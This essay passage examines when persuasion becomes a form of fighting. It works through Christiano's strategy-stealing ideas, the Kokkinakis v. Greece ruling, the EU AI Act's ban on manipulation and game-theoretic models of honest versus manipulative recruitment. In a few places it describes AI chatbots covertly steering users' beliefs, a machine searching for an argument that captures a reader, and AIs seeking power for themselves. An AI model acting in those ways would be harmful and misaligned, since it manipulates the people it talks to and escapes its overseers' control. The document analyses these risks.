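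It may be more revealing to ask whether the persuasion would fail if the listener knew how it worked. The forged accounts would fail. The candlelit supper would probably still work, since guests know that singing together makes people feel close, and they sing anyway. But open pressure would also still work, as with the father's threat, which is effective because his daughter understands it. The test also rules out some kindness, such as a teacher praising a nervous pupil more than her work deserves.

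Another warning sign is that the listener can't leave. People worry more about preaching in a hospital ward than on a street corner, and a visitor who leaves when asked does little harm. But a prisoner can have an honest conversation with a chaplain, and most victims of telephone fraud could have hung up at any time. Being free to leave also gives little protection against persuasion that works within a minute.

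The persuader's aim matters too. A swindler has the same aim as a burglar, so persuasion can reasonably be called fighting when it aims to take control of what the listener owns or decides. But charity collectors also want the listener's money, and recruiters want to change people's decisions, so a test based on aims has to separate asking from taking. Perhaps it could consider whether the persuader would accept a refusal from someone who had understood the request and thought it over. The test also doesn't cover influence that nobody intended, as when a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking and it happens to change their politics.

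The last test is whether the method would work equally well for a false or harmful conclusion. A fistfight shows onlookers who is stronger, but not who is right. Honest argument does better because, as Costello and colleagues found, having to be accurate hampers a false case much more than a true one. A weakness of this test is that charm, eloquence and good cooking also fail it, since they can help spread any creed.

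Indifference to the merits comes closest to explaining why winning a fight proves nothing, but it isn't enough to make persuasion a form of fighting. The Callers' ordinary suppers would attract people to a bad creed as well as to a good one, but they aren't an attack, because the guests go home, talk it over with their families and can stay away next week. Persuasion is most like fighting when the method would work whatever the merits, the persuader uses it to gain control of something that belongs to the listener, and the listener has no fair chance to notice, refuse or reconsider. These conditions are all matters of degree, so there will be borderline cases.

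### Capturing an AI by persuading its owner

Christiano lists "persuasion as fragility" among the ways strategy-stealing could fail. Suppose an AI manages a large fortune and its goal is to do whatever Paul wants. Someone who is after the fortune can change what Paul wants instead of defeating the AI or hurting Paul, because the AI will serve his new wishes as faithfully as it served the old ones. The fortune is then used for the attacker's purposes, as it might be after a successful raid, but without destruction or death.

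Rich people have always attracted persuaders, but the people around them used to provide some protection. If a mill owner came home from supper determined to give her mill to a group that had won her over that evening, her manager would ask questions, her lawyer would stall and her sons would object. A perfectly obedient AI could complete the transfer that night. The more reliably an AI does what its owner wants, the more an attacker gains by changing the owner's mind.

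This danger is also one-sided. An AI built to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't follow a person's wishes, as Paul's AI does, so its rivals can't redirect it by talking to someone. They would have to change the AI itself, which means Paul's side can't copy the attack. This problem would remain even if Paul's values and the paperclip maker's were equally appealing to everyone else.

An attacker may not even need to change what Paul ultimately wants, because Paul could keep the same values and be wrong about who will look after the things he cares about. In the comments on his essay, Christiano says he worries about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

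An AI could instead serve what Paul would want after careful reflection. Christiano says in the comments that he usually means something like this by "preference". Such an AI might refuse to sign away the mill on the morning after the soup. But it would have to decide which changes in Paul were growth and which were damage, which would require tests like the five above. If it worked out the answer by simulating Paul listening to arguments, an argument that could capture Paul might also capture the simulated Paul. Christiano also accepts that any particular process of reflection could go wrong, for example by producing a selfish Paul whose values conflict with the present Paul's.

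An AI that tries to protect Paul by overruling him every time he changes his mind takes control from him, just as the attacker hoped to. Paul could protect himself by refusing to talk to strangers, but that would also cut him off from those with honest arguments.

### The tests on five cases

The table applies the tests to five kinds of persuasion, in typical versions of each.

| Case | Bypasses judgment? | Fails if understood? | Listener can't leave? | Aims to take control? | Works for any conclusion? |
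|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missionary offers reasons | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| A missionary ties aid to conversion | No | No | Not if the need is desperate | Yes | Yes |
| An AI companion slowly promotes a creed | Partly | Probably | Often hard to | Depends on the operator | Yes |
| An AI sends each person true but selected arguments | No | Partly | No | Depends on the sender | Mostly |
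| An AI searches for any argument that works | Not obviously | Probably | Too late once heard | Yes | Yes |

A missionary who offers reasons isn't fighting, even if she converts a whole valley. Some of her reasons may be claims about the next world that nobody can check, but her listeners know that and can discount them. If she keeps arguing after they have asked her to stop, she becomes a nuisance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can push rational arguments on a person too hard without manipulating them.

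When aid depends on conversion, a hungry widow can still understand what the Callers are offering and why, and she converts because her children need to eat. Since she would attend any temple that gave her grain, her conversion is no evidence that the creed is good. But the Callers are making an offer rather than a threat, because refusing leaves her no worse off than if they had never come. That would no longer be true if they had first bought up all the grain in the valley. Aid without conditions may win more converts in the end, but those who accept it remain free to keep their own gods.

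The AI companion shows why the tests have to apply to whole campaigns as well as single messages. Imagine a lonely widower who talks to a chatbot every evening. Once a week it mentions, in passing, how happy the Callers seem. Any one of these remarks would do him no harm, and he would probably not object to it. After two years he has heard a hundred of them from the source he trusts most, and he might object strongly if he saw them in a list with the operator's instructions at the top. He can stop using the chatbot whenever he likes, but he would lose his only confidant. If the operator planned the remarks to gain followers, the campaign comes close to fighting. If the chatbot picked up the habit in training, nobody has attacked him, but he needs protection just as much.

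Selected truths are harder to judge because every statement is accurate. Suppose a family gives the Callers' school a 20% chance of being better than its rival, and an AI sends three favourable facts. Each would be twice as likely to turn up in a random sample of facts if the school were better. If the family treats them as a random sample, it multiplies its odds by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1, or 67%. But if the AI could have found three good facts about any school, they are not evidence that this one is better, and the family should stay at 20%.

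Being wary doesn't fully solve this. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models a sender who gathers findings in private and chooses which to reveal. She can't fake findings, but the listener doesn't know how many tests she could run, so he may not know whether she has held any back. Under general conditions, she does as well as a sender who has to commit to a test in advance. In the earlier valley example, a sender who committed in advance doubled the school's enrolment.

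Selecting which facts to present is worse when each person is sent different ones. A Keeper can write the missing facts under a poster the Callers put up in the square, but if the Callers send ten thousand private messages, no Keeper knows which facts to supply to whom. Still, all advocacy involves selecting facts, and even nutrition labels may steer shoppers towards health and away from taste. Calling this fighting seems wrong as long as the listener can easily hear from the other side.

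The last case is Christiano's example of a brute-force search for an argument that makes someone want to maximize complexity. Hardly anyone values complexity for its own sake, so the conclusion's ordinary appeal wouldn't explain why the argument worked. Suppose a machine tries a million arguments on an accurate model of a reader, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working for reasons unrelated to its merits. About ten will work. The machine sends her the most persuasive one, and she reads it carefully, finds no mistake and devotes her life to maximizing complexity.

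Her judgment was fully engaged, so this case seems different from the soup. But if the machine had searched for an argument for simplicity, it probably would have found one too. Her conversion shows that the search was large, but it is almost no evidence about complexity. If she knew this, she would have good reason to distrust her conviction.

Using a computer to search for arguments isn't wrong in itself. Mathematicians do it to find proofs, but they check independently that an argument is valid before keeping it, while the machine in this example keeps whatever convinces the listener. When the purpose is to capture the listener's resources, this search is the clearest of the five cases of fighting with words. Nobody knows whether arguments this powerful exist. Hackenburg and colleagues' system for choosing replies did a very small version of the search, and its effect was correspondingly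 small.

### How courts and regulators draw the line

Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman from Crete, became a Jehovah's Witness in 1936, and the police arrested him more than sixty times for trying to convert people. In March 1986 he and his wife called on Georgia Kyriakaki, whose husband was the cantor at a local Orthodox church. They talked about pacifism and read to her from a religious book for ten or fifteen minutes, until the police, called by her husband, arrived. A court convicted them both. An appeal court acquitted his wife and reduced his sentence to three months in prison, which could be converted into a fine.

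Greek law prohibited "proselytism", which it defined as an attempt to undermine the beliefs of someone of another faith by means such as inducements, material assistance, fraud, or taking advantage of the person's inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety. These overlap with several of the tests above, since fraud fails when the listener understands it, and a person in need may be unable to walk away. The law treated the offence as more serious in a school or charity. Greek courts convicted people for offering refugees cheap housing if they changed church, and for offering a scholarship abroad.

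In the resulting judgment, *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that religious freedom includes a right to try to convince one's neighbour. The judges reasoned that without this right, the freedom to change religion would mean little in practice. They distinguished bearing witness from "improper proselytism", which could include offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress, or even using violence or brainwashing. These examples came from a 1956 report produced under the World Council of Churches. A state could punish improper proselytism, but the judges declined to define it in general terms.

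Greece lost because its courts had repeated the wording of the law without showing what Kokkinakis had done that was improper. The Independent reported a six-to-three vote. The transparency test gives a slightly different result. Kyriakaki testified that she would not have let the couple in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses, so they got in partly because she didn't know who they were. But she also said that the conversation didn't affect her beliefs, and hiding one's affiliation for a few minutes is a poor reason to send someone to prison.

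The European Union's AI Act approaches the problem from another direction. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI, and the prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

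- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- That behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

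The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at manipulation that people don't notice. The European Commission reads it more broadly, to include techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. This avoids the main weakness of the transparency test. The Commission also says the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they lead to higher ratings. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

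Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted.

The condition about harm probably puts most changes in values outside the ban. If the widower's chatbot leads him to give the Callers his house, he has plausibly suffered significant harm. If it only leads him to join them for supper and stop being lonely, the ban may not apply, whatever methods the chatbot used. Selected truths might count as misleading information, but the ban would cover them only if they led to significant harm. It could also cover the brute-force search if the victim gave up her savings or her family for the sake of complexity.

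Greek law protected people's beliefs from improper methods whether or not the change made them worse off, and a visit that changed nothing could still lead to a conviction. The AI Act protects people from harmful decisions and mostly doesn't cover what they come to believe. A campaign that peacefully moved a whole population from one creed to another could therefore comply with the Act, even if the method would have worked for any creed. The Act may also leave a gap for amateurs, because its duties for users don't cover purely personal, non-professional activity. It's unclear whether a volunteer missionary with a chatbot falls under that exception, but the company that supplied the chatbot would still have to obey the ban.

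### Whether the label justifies censorship

Once people accept that persuasion can be fighting, a government can call any unwelcome missionary an aggressor and send the police. Greece shows that the risk is real. According to figures that Kokkinakis provided and the Greek government didn't dispute, police made 4,400 arrests of Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208. Fewer than one arrest in twenty led to a conviction, but an arrest is frightening enough to discourage people from talking about their faith.

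In 1953 Greece's Supreme Administrative Court said that purely spiritual teaching was not proselytism, even if it exposed the errors of other religions and drew their followers away. Yet Greek courts also convicted people for sending booklets to Orthodox priests and for comparing the Church to a theatre. Kokkinakis argued that the law was vague enough to cover any religious conversation, and that nobody could imagine an Orthodox Christian being prosecuted for winning over a Catholic. The European Court of Human Rights found the law clear enough when read with the published case law. Pettiti (1993), a judge in the majority, disagreed about the law in *Partly Concurring Opinion of Judge Pettiti*, holding that Greece's criminal legislation on proselytism violated religious freedom whatever the facts of the case.

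The history is a good reason to be cautious about criminal law, but it doesn't show that all persuasion is innocent. Calling something an attack also doesn't determine how people may respond to it. People may take away a bowl of drugged soup, by force if necessary. The fitting response to selected facts is to supply the missing ones, and the fitting response to a chatbot with a hidden sponsor is to disclose the sponsor. The definition of fighting doesn't settle whether it is ever right to answer manipulation with manipulation.

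Censorship also does badly on the same tests. A censor decides what listeners may consider, and they usually can't opt out. A ban on preaching works as well against a true creed as against a false one. Anyone who objects to manipulation because it overrides people's judgment should object to most censorship too. A Keeper who wants to silence the Callers for making a better case is the one who has started fighting.

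This suggests some limits on using the label. It should apply only to a specific method identified in evidence, never to a whole creed. People who use it should accept the same restriction themselves, so Keepers who want to ban secretly sponsored chatbots have to give up their own. When it is unclear whether someone is fighting, people should keep treating what that person does as speech. These limits will let some real manipulation through, probably including many slow campaigns by AI companions, but Greece, without such limits, arrested thousands of people for talking about religion.

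The brute-force case remains difficult even with these limits. The woman who now lives for complexity will say that she has thought it through and wants no help. Forcing her to listen to a second machine until she changes back would override her judgment again, this time for purposes her rescuers prefer. Friends can offer to tell her how the first machine found its argument, and she may agree to listen. If she refuses, they can do little that respects her present wishes, so the case for acting is much stronger before anyone sends her the argument than afterwards.

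## Whether good values must recruit aggressively or accept a smaller share

If the Keepers leave their neighbours alone, they lose people quickly. If they copy everything the Callers do, they lose people more slowly, but they have to frighten waverers, which they think is wrong. Anyone whose values limit how they may treat other people can face this dilemma of whether to break those limits or accept a smaller share of adherents. The dilemma disappears if the forbidden methods don't win anyone over, if nothing important is lost by having a smaller share, or if both sides can agree not to use those methods.

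The Keepers could also recruit, but only by honest means. The invented breakdown of the Callers' advantage into technique, willingness and content roughly shows what each choice is worth.

| What the Keepers do | Callers' remaining advantage | Time for the Keepers to fall from 50% to 10% of the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recruit | 0.05 | 44 years |
| Recruit honestly | 0.02 | 110 years |
| Recruit by all the Callers' methods | 0.01 | 220 years |

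Honest recruitment closes most of the gap that any recruitment could close. Frightening people would slow the Keepers' decline further but not stop it. Harsh methods matter most when the two sides are nearly level. For example, if larger families added 0.015 a year to the Keepers' growth, the Keepers would slowly lose ground with honest recruitment and slowly gain it with the Callers' methods.

### The case for not recruiting

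Apart from the Keepers' principle of leaving others alone, there is a strategic reason not to recruit. Christiano's *Against moral advocacy* (2013) argued that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* describes one version of this worry, in which one group spreads its values, others respond by spreading opposing ones, and everyone ends up where they began but with less time and money.

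Christiano's post was a reply to Brian Tomasik's essay in favour of spreading values. Tomasik resisted at first but later added a note to the essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, saying that compromise has more strategic value than he had realized. He still thought that people should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they care about, but that pure self-promotion wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit both sides.

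Baumann thinks the worry applies to fewer cases of recruitment than it seems to. Values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare. If a Keeper persuades a selfish man to help his neighbours, most Callers won't feel they have lost anything. Baumann also notes that people often keep the values they encounter first, or those of someone they respect. If the Keepers say nothing, a young person in the valley may never consider their way of life, and their silence doesn't seem to respect her judgment.

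The strategic argument against recruiting applies mainly to promotion that gives no reasons and provokes rivals to campaign in return. People who object to recruiting on principle can accept this and still decline to recruit, but they should expect to depend on having children and keeping existing members, as the Druze do.

### A game between two recruiters

Suppose the Keepers and the Callers have equally appealing creeds, and each group chooses between honest recruitment and manipulation. If both make the same choice, each gets 50% of the valley. If only one manipulates, it gets 70% and the other gets 30%.

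Manipulation also damages public reasoning, because people who have been manipulated enough stop trusting one another's word. Suppose both communities care about this damage, and each loses 10 points for every community that manipulates. A lone manipulator then scores 70 − 10 = 60, and its honest rival scores 30 − 10 = 20. If both manipulate, each scores 50 − 20 = 30. The table lists the Keepers' score first.

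| | Callers honest | Callers manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers honest | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| Keepers manipulate | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

The Keepers and the Callers each score 10 points more by manipulating, whatever the other side does. Both therefore manipulate and score 30, although each would have scored 50 if both had been honest. This negative-sum contest is a prisoner's dilemma, and a pact to recruit honestly would give each side 20 more points.

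A pact might even hold without anyone to enforce it. Baumann points out that contests over values are repeated, which makes cooperation a plausible strategy. Suppose each side stays honest until the other manipulates, and then manipulates in every later round. If manipulating first gains a side 10 points in the current round and loses it 20 in every later one, that side should expect a net loss as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

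The result changes if the Callers care only about their share. The Keepers' scores stay the same, but the Callers' scores are now just their percentages.

| | Callers honest | Callers manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers honest | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| Keepers manipulate | 60, 30 | 30, 50 |

The Callers still do better by manipulating, whatever the Keepers do. But if both sides manipulate, the Callers get 50, the same as if both were honest. A pact would gain the Keepers 20 points and the Callers nothing, so the Callers have no reason to sign. Because only one side wants the contest to end, it is the kind Carlsmith wanted to distinguish from arms races.

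The Keepers could still offer not to recruit in some of the villages in return for an honest contest. If that contest ended with 60% for the Callers and 40% for the Keepers, both sides would score 10 points more than if both manipulated. A side may therefore have to accept a smaller share to get an honest contest. If such a deal is possible, the contest is negative-sum after all, since both sides prefer the deal to mutual manipulation.

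### How large the gain and the damage are

A side that manipulates gains 20 points of adherents whatever the other side does, and a side that cares about public reasoning counts the damage from its own manipulation as only 10 points. If the Keepers instead counted the damage as 25 points for each manipulator, they would do better to stay honest even against manipulative Callers, scoring 30 − 25 = 5 rather than the 50 − 50 = 0 they would get by manipulating too. They would not need a pact to stay honest, but they would end up with only 30% of the valley.

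The Keepers' choice therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured for whole societies. The AI experiments suggest that someone with a true case gains little by lying. If lying gains only 5 points of adherents, a group that counts the damage from lying as equal to 10 points should choose honesty on its own.

However, these experiments tested only short text conversations with strangers, not a father's threat to disown his daughter or years of hints from a trusted companion. Using guilt, fear and dependence may well win over more people than making false statements does, so a community may give up more influence by refusing to use them than by refusing to lie.

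### Why honest argument might win in the end

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives honest recruiters a reason for hope. He calls reasoned debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it is stronger in the hands of the good side than the bad side. Logic, used properly, can prove only true things, so in good conditions the people who are right can offer better evidence. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people.

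Alexander thinks rhetoric and storytelling are symmetric too. Martin Luther King and Hitler both made persuasive emotional appeals. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and whose life company-funded research saved. If both sides use only such methods, the side with more talent or luck wins, and the good side should win about half the time.

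Alexander's example of fascism suggests that even winning by force can depend on earlier persuasion. Opponents of fascism could probably beat fascists in a fight today because they outnumber them, but they came to outnumber them because people rejected fascism on its merits. This is his answer to the objection that good people usually have more friends, and so win fights too.

A small advantage from better arguments would take a long time to show. Suppose a coin toss each decade decides which side has the better speakers, which gives that side an advantage of 0.05 a year until the next toss, and the side that is right always gains an extra 0.01 a year from its arguments. The growth model tracks the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Each decade, luck moves that number up or down by 0.5, and the arguments move it up by 0.1. After 25 decades, the arguments have added 2.5. Luck partly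 cancels out over that time, so its typical total effect is also 2.5 (0.5 times the square root of 25). Argument therefore takes 250 years to matter as much as luck, and the Callers may have passed their unrepealable rule about the water supply by then.

Alexander himself says that debate works slowly, wins partial victories, and works only on people who are willing to talk in good faith and able to follow the issues. Slate Star Codex sets out minimum conditions for a productive debate:

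- Two people with opposing views talk to each other, instead of one of them addressing an audience.
- Both have chosen to be there and hope to get something out of it.
- They respect each other and accept that they may be the one who is wrong.
- Nobody is cheering or keeping score.
- They agree on the subject and stick to it.

Few political arguments meet these conditions, so Alexander thinks people have hardly tried debate and that it is too early to call it a failure. When he published an essay against voting for Donald Trump in 2016, several Trump supporters wrote that it had changed some of their views but not their vote. Two readers who leaned towards Hillary Clinton said that arguments for Trump in the comments had nearly convinced them. This is anecdotal evidence from readers of an argumentative blog, but it fits his claim that people change their minds in small steps.

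Opponents can also investigate a question together. Two researchers had reported that correcting people's false beliefs could make them hold those beliefs more firmly, and two others found the opposite. All four then designed a larger study, which found that corrections generally did not backfire. This is a good model for factual disputes, but it would be harder to use in the valley, where the Keepers and the Callers could jointly study how happy people are in each community and still disagree about whether to leave the neighbours alone.

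We have less reason to expect good people to have more compelling moral principles than to expect them to have better evidence. Fairness arguments had wide appeal in the Swedish research, but a principle can appeal widely without being right. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines the term more broadly, as a weapon that is inherently more powerful for one side, whichever side that is. Television advertising, for example, favours whoever has more money, and long public meetings favour whoever has free evenings.

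Reasoned debate might even favour the wrong side. Alexander raised this possibility in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), an essay that became an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, after reading *The Secret of Our Success*, a book about how useful customs develop without anyone designing them. Some communities in the Amazon spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter manioc, which removes a poison that acts too slowly for most people to notice. A critic who demanded a reason for all that work could win the debate, and everybody would become ill if they then stopped doing it. The Keepers' custom of leaving one another alone might also have benefits that no Keeper can explain.

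Alexander thinks people should use symmetric methods as well as debate, because their opponents will, but shouldn't mistake them for a long-term solution. His view allows the Keepers to recruit with good speakers, moving stories and pleasant suppers, provided the stories are true and the guests can think things over afterwards. They can do all of this without manipulating anyone by the tests described earlier.

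### Whether manipulation defeats the value it spreads

Suppose the Keepers use guilt and false rumours to win over 1,000 Callers. The valley now has 1,000 more people who say that everyone should decide for themselves how to live, but none of them got to make that decision fairly. Spreading respect for people's judgment by manipulating them may therefore seem self-defeating.

Whether that's right depends on what the value requires. If it forbids Keepers to manipulate anyone, they have violated it, however many people join. But if it requires them to reduce manipulation overall, manipulating people might achieve that. The 1,000 converts could give the Keepers enough votes to stop the Callers frightening children, and 10,000 children might then grow up better able to think for themselves. Similarly, someone whose aim is to reduce lying overall can lie to prevent many more lies without contradicting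 themselves. So the claim of self-defeat is correct for values that restrict conduct, but not for all values that favour good judgment.

Even people who care only about the result have practical reasons for caution. The rumours that brought the 1,000 in would have worked for any creed, so a Caller with better rumours may take those people back. Anyone who discovers the trick will also stop trusting Keepers, whose reputation for honesty was one of their few advantages. Aggressive campaigns can also create opponents. Baumann's example is the Westboro Baptist Church, an American church known for picketing against gay people, whose campaign may have produced more gay rights activists.

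A longer-term danger is that recruiting makes the recruiters less honest as a group. Suppose one Keeper recruiter in ten bends the truth, each of these brings in twice as many new recruiters as an honest one does, and newcomers copy the methods of whoever brought them in. The ratio of truth-benders to honest recruiters starts at 1:9 and doubles with each generation. After four generations it is 16:9, so 64% of recruiters bend the truth, even though no honest recruiter has started doing so. The Keepers may have planned to return to honesty once they had won, but by then most of the people who would have to change have never recruited honestly.

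There is historical evidence that a group's outward behaviour can change its beliefs. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on whether people will eventually aim at what is best, cites the Mormon church, where polygamy was once a defining practice. The church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. That pressure came from the law rather than from competition for converts, so the case shows only that a community can come to believe in something it first did because it had to.

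Honest recruiters will also notice which parts of their message people like, and may stop mentioning the rest. But a community that forbids lying can check whether its recruiters have lied and dismiss those who have, while a community that has decided to use whatever works has no such rule to enforce.

### When one's own values may be mistaken

So far the Keepers have been sure that their values are better, but perhaps they shouldn't be. A Keeper who has thought about how to live more carefully than 99.9% of the valley still has about twenty equals among its 20,000 people, and some of them are probably Callers.

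Suppose this Keeper is 60% sure that the Keepers' values are better than the Callers' and wants the better values to spread, whichever they are. In the two-player game, manipulation moves 20 points of adherents to the Keepers. This has a 60% chance of helping the better side and a 40% chance of hurting it, so the expected gain is 12 − 8 = 4 points. If the damage to public reasoning still counts for 10, manipulation isn't worth it. The Keeper would have to be more than 75% sure for the gain to exceed the damage.

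Offering arguments has less of this problem. If open debate favours the better side even slightly, the Keeper gains from it whether that side is the Keepers or the Callers. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with a story about Sally, a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She can't force him to take medicine because he is a powerful politician, so they agree that both will take it. He recovers, but Alexander adds that the other half of the time, Sally does. Both had a reason to accept the treatment, since each expected it to cure the other.

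Advocates who doubt their own values have reason to argue rather than manipulate, but they needn't stay silent. A good argument can help listeners even if its author is wrong, as long as they can judge it and hear the replies. Baumann separates the part of advocacy that helps people reflect, by setting out arguments on both sides, from the part that only promotes the advocate's own view. Only promotion raises a problem for cooperation, though he thinks even that can help by giving people a wider range of plausible values to choose from.

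This reasoning restrains only people who have doubts. A fanatic who is 99% sure will conclude that manipulation is worthwhile, and so might a sensible person who is 99% sure that slavery is wrong. The reasoning also works only if people want whatever is truly better to win. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people instead want more of the particular things they like, and that many would see the person they might become after long reflection as undesirably alien.

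Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a similar temptation on a larger scale. If most possible futures are much worse than the best one, and few people will ever come to share someone's values, it might seem that this person should gain as much power as possible. In their example, someone with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold. If people's values never converge, this improves the future by about a millionth of what it would be worth if that person controlled everything.

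Forethought compares this with a world where many people would reach the same values if they thought carefully. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future if it survives would on average achieve 10% of the best possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then be worth about a millionth of the best future, and Forethought thinks someone who devoted their life to the problem could do more than that. The best cooperative actions would therefore achieve more in the second world than seizing power would in the first.

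By the same argument, people may do more good by protecting everyone's ability to think well than by recruiting others to their own values. But this depends on a reasonable chance that careful thought leads people to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people would both reach the right values and act on them, and they accept that someone certain they live in the first world would have an argument for seeking power.

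### What a smaller share costs

How much the Keepers lose when their share falls depends on what they want. Some aims need very few supporters. Baumann notes that most societies show little concern for farm animals, yet laws on stunning before slaughter and basic welfare prevent much of the suffering that would otherwise occur. If a small number of supporters can secure a value's easiest and most useful aims, the Keepers may lose much less by falling from 50% of the population to 20% than by falling from 5% to nothing.

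A minority can also trade to get more of what it values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins, because their owners would rather have his money. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, he can start recycling in return for her promise to stop littering, and both will think the world is better.

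Suppose the valley has 80 plots of farmland and 20 plots of marsh, and the Keepers, now a fifth of the population, own a fifth of each. The Keepers care only about preserving the marsh, while the Callers care only about farming. If the Keepers swap their 16 farm plots for the Callers' 16 marsh plots, the Keepers go from owning 20% of what they value to 100%, and the Callers go from 80% to 100%.

No such trade is possible if both communities want only farmland and always want more. Bargaining then leaves the Keepers with the same fifth of the farmland they started with. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about values for which twice the resources are always twice as good. If several such values compete, and each is best served by its own very specific use of resources, trade is unlikely to add much, and a value's share before trade matters a great deal.

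Groups that agree on a lot can also find it harder to trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each gain more from trading with Claudia than with each other. The Keepers have the same problem with the Callers, because both groups care about recruitment. The Callers want their neighbours to convert and the Keepers want them left in peace, and nobody can do both to one family. Trade can therefore get the Keepers their marsh much more easily than undisturbed evenings.

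A small group can sometimes make up for lost members by saving. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care about others in the distant future may invest more and eventually own more of the world, without persuading anyone. If the Keepers start with 20% of the valley's wealth and their wealth grows by 3% a year while the Callers' grows by 2%, the Keepers own about 40% after a century. But patient people can have bad values too, and the important decisions may come before the savings have grown.

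Trade also depends on who makes the rules. If the valley council decides by majority vote, the Callers could ban something that matters a lot to the Keepers and very little to themselves, and the Keepers couldn't get the ban lifted no matter what they offered. If a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody among them to trade for the better values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a minority as small as one person in a million might be enough, but it must control something that others want.

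Threats could undo much of what trade achieves. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he pays or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. The Keepers' love of the marsh made the trade possible, but it also means the Callers could threaten to damage the marsh.

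Carrying out even a few threats could greatly reduce the total value if bad things can be much worse than good things are good. Suppose people use 95% of the valley's resources for things worth 1 point per percent, and 5% to carry out threats that do 20 points of harm per percent. The total is 95 − 100 = −5, which is worse than an empty valley's total of 0. If the threats did only 2 points of harm per percent, the total would be 85.

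People with good values may be less willing to make threats, as well as less willing to manipulate. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this. A minority can also use the rules that protect it to threaten others. The Callers, for example, could use their own veto over the water supply to block repairs until the Keepers send their children to the Callers' school.

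## Ways to protect people's judgment from competing persuaders

A Keeper who wonders whether the Callers are right has to talk to Callers to find out, and they want to recruit her. In 2021, Christiano suggested how people in her position might work out what they value without falling behind their rivals in the meantime.

### Decoupling deliberation from competition

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world, and talking with other people to settle disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements, and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whichever ideology spreads best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. He would prefer people to adopt views they really believe, and to rely on an AI only when they trust its judgment more than their own.

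Christiano explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob. They could agree to stop competing until they have decided what they want, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since a factory built today might give its owner an advantage later. Christiano proposes instead that they "decouple" competing from deciding what they want. They would go on competing but try to keep the contest from affecting their conclusions. Without AI they can only partly manage this. They could compete for thirty years and think afterwards, but by then the competition would have changed them.

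AI systems that reliably do what their owners want could compete in their owners' place. Suppose Alice and Bob each give an AI $1 million to invest and protect. After twenty years, Alice's AI has $3 million and Bob's has $2 million. Alice has spent those years reading, raising children and arguing with friends, and has decided that she wants to preserve marshland. Bob has decided to build temples. Each now tells their AI how to spend the money. The competition between the AIs determined only how much each person had to spend.

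The AIs gathered flexible influence in those twenty years, so the plan depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. If Bob lets his AI lie and Alice doesn't, she may end up with less influence. The plan also needs AIs that stay loyal. Otherwise, Alice's best way to keep up with Bob might be to empower an AI that seeks power for itself, which would make it a second rival.

Christiano imagined people taking ten years or more to think, perhaps a generation, but he later conceded in the comments that this might not be realistic. He tentatively guessed that people and their AIs would quickly reach agreements to protect those who take longer to think from losing too much.

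### How persuasion gets back in

Alice can't do all her thinking alone. Bob knows things she doesn't, and she can judge his way of life better if she hears the case for it from someone who takes it seriously. They also have to discuss what to do with the things they share. But when they talk, either of them can leave out awkward facts or play on the other's fears.

If Alice and Bob each suspect the other of getting better at manipulation, both have a reason to hurry. Alice may rely on an AI she hasn't had time to check, because whoever becomes cleverer first can persuade the other. Having a loyal AI also makes her a more valuable target, since Bob can redirect everything the AI has collected by changing what she wants.

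Mistrust does harm even if nobody manipulates anyone. One commenter worried that people would be unable to tell whether others were reasoning with them in good faith. Small groups whose members trust one another could still think together, but outsiders would have no reason to believe what those groups reported.

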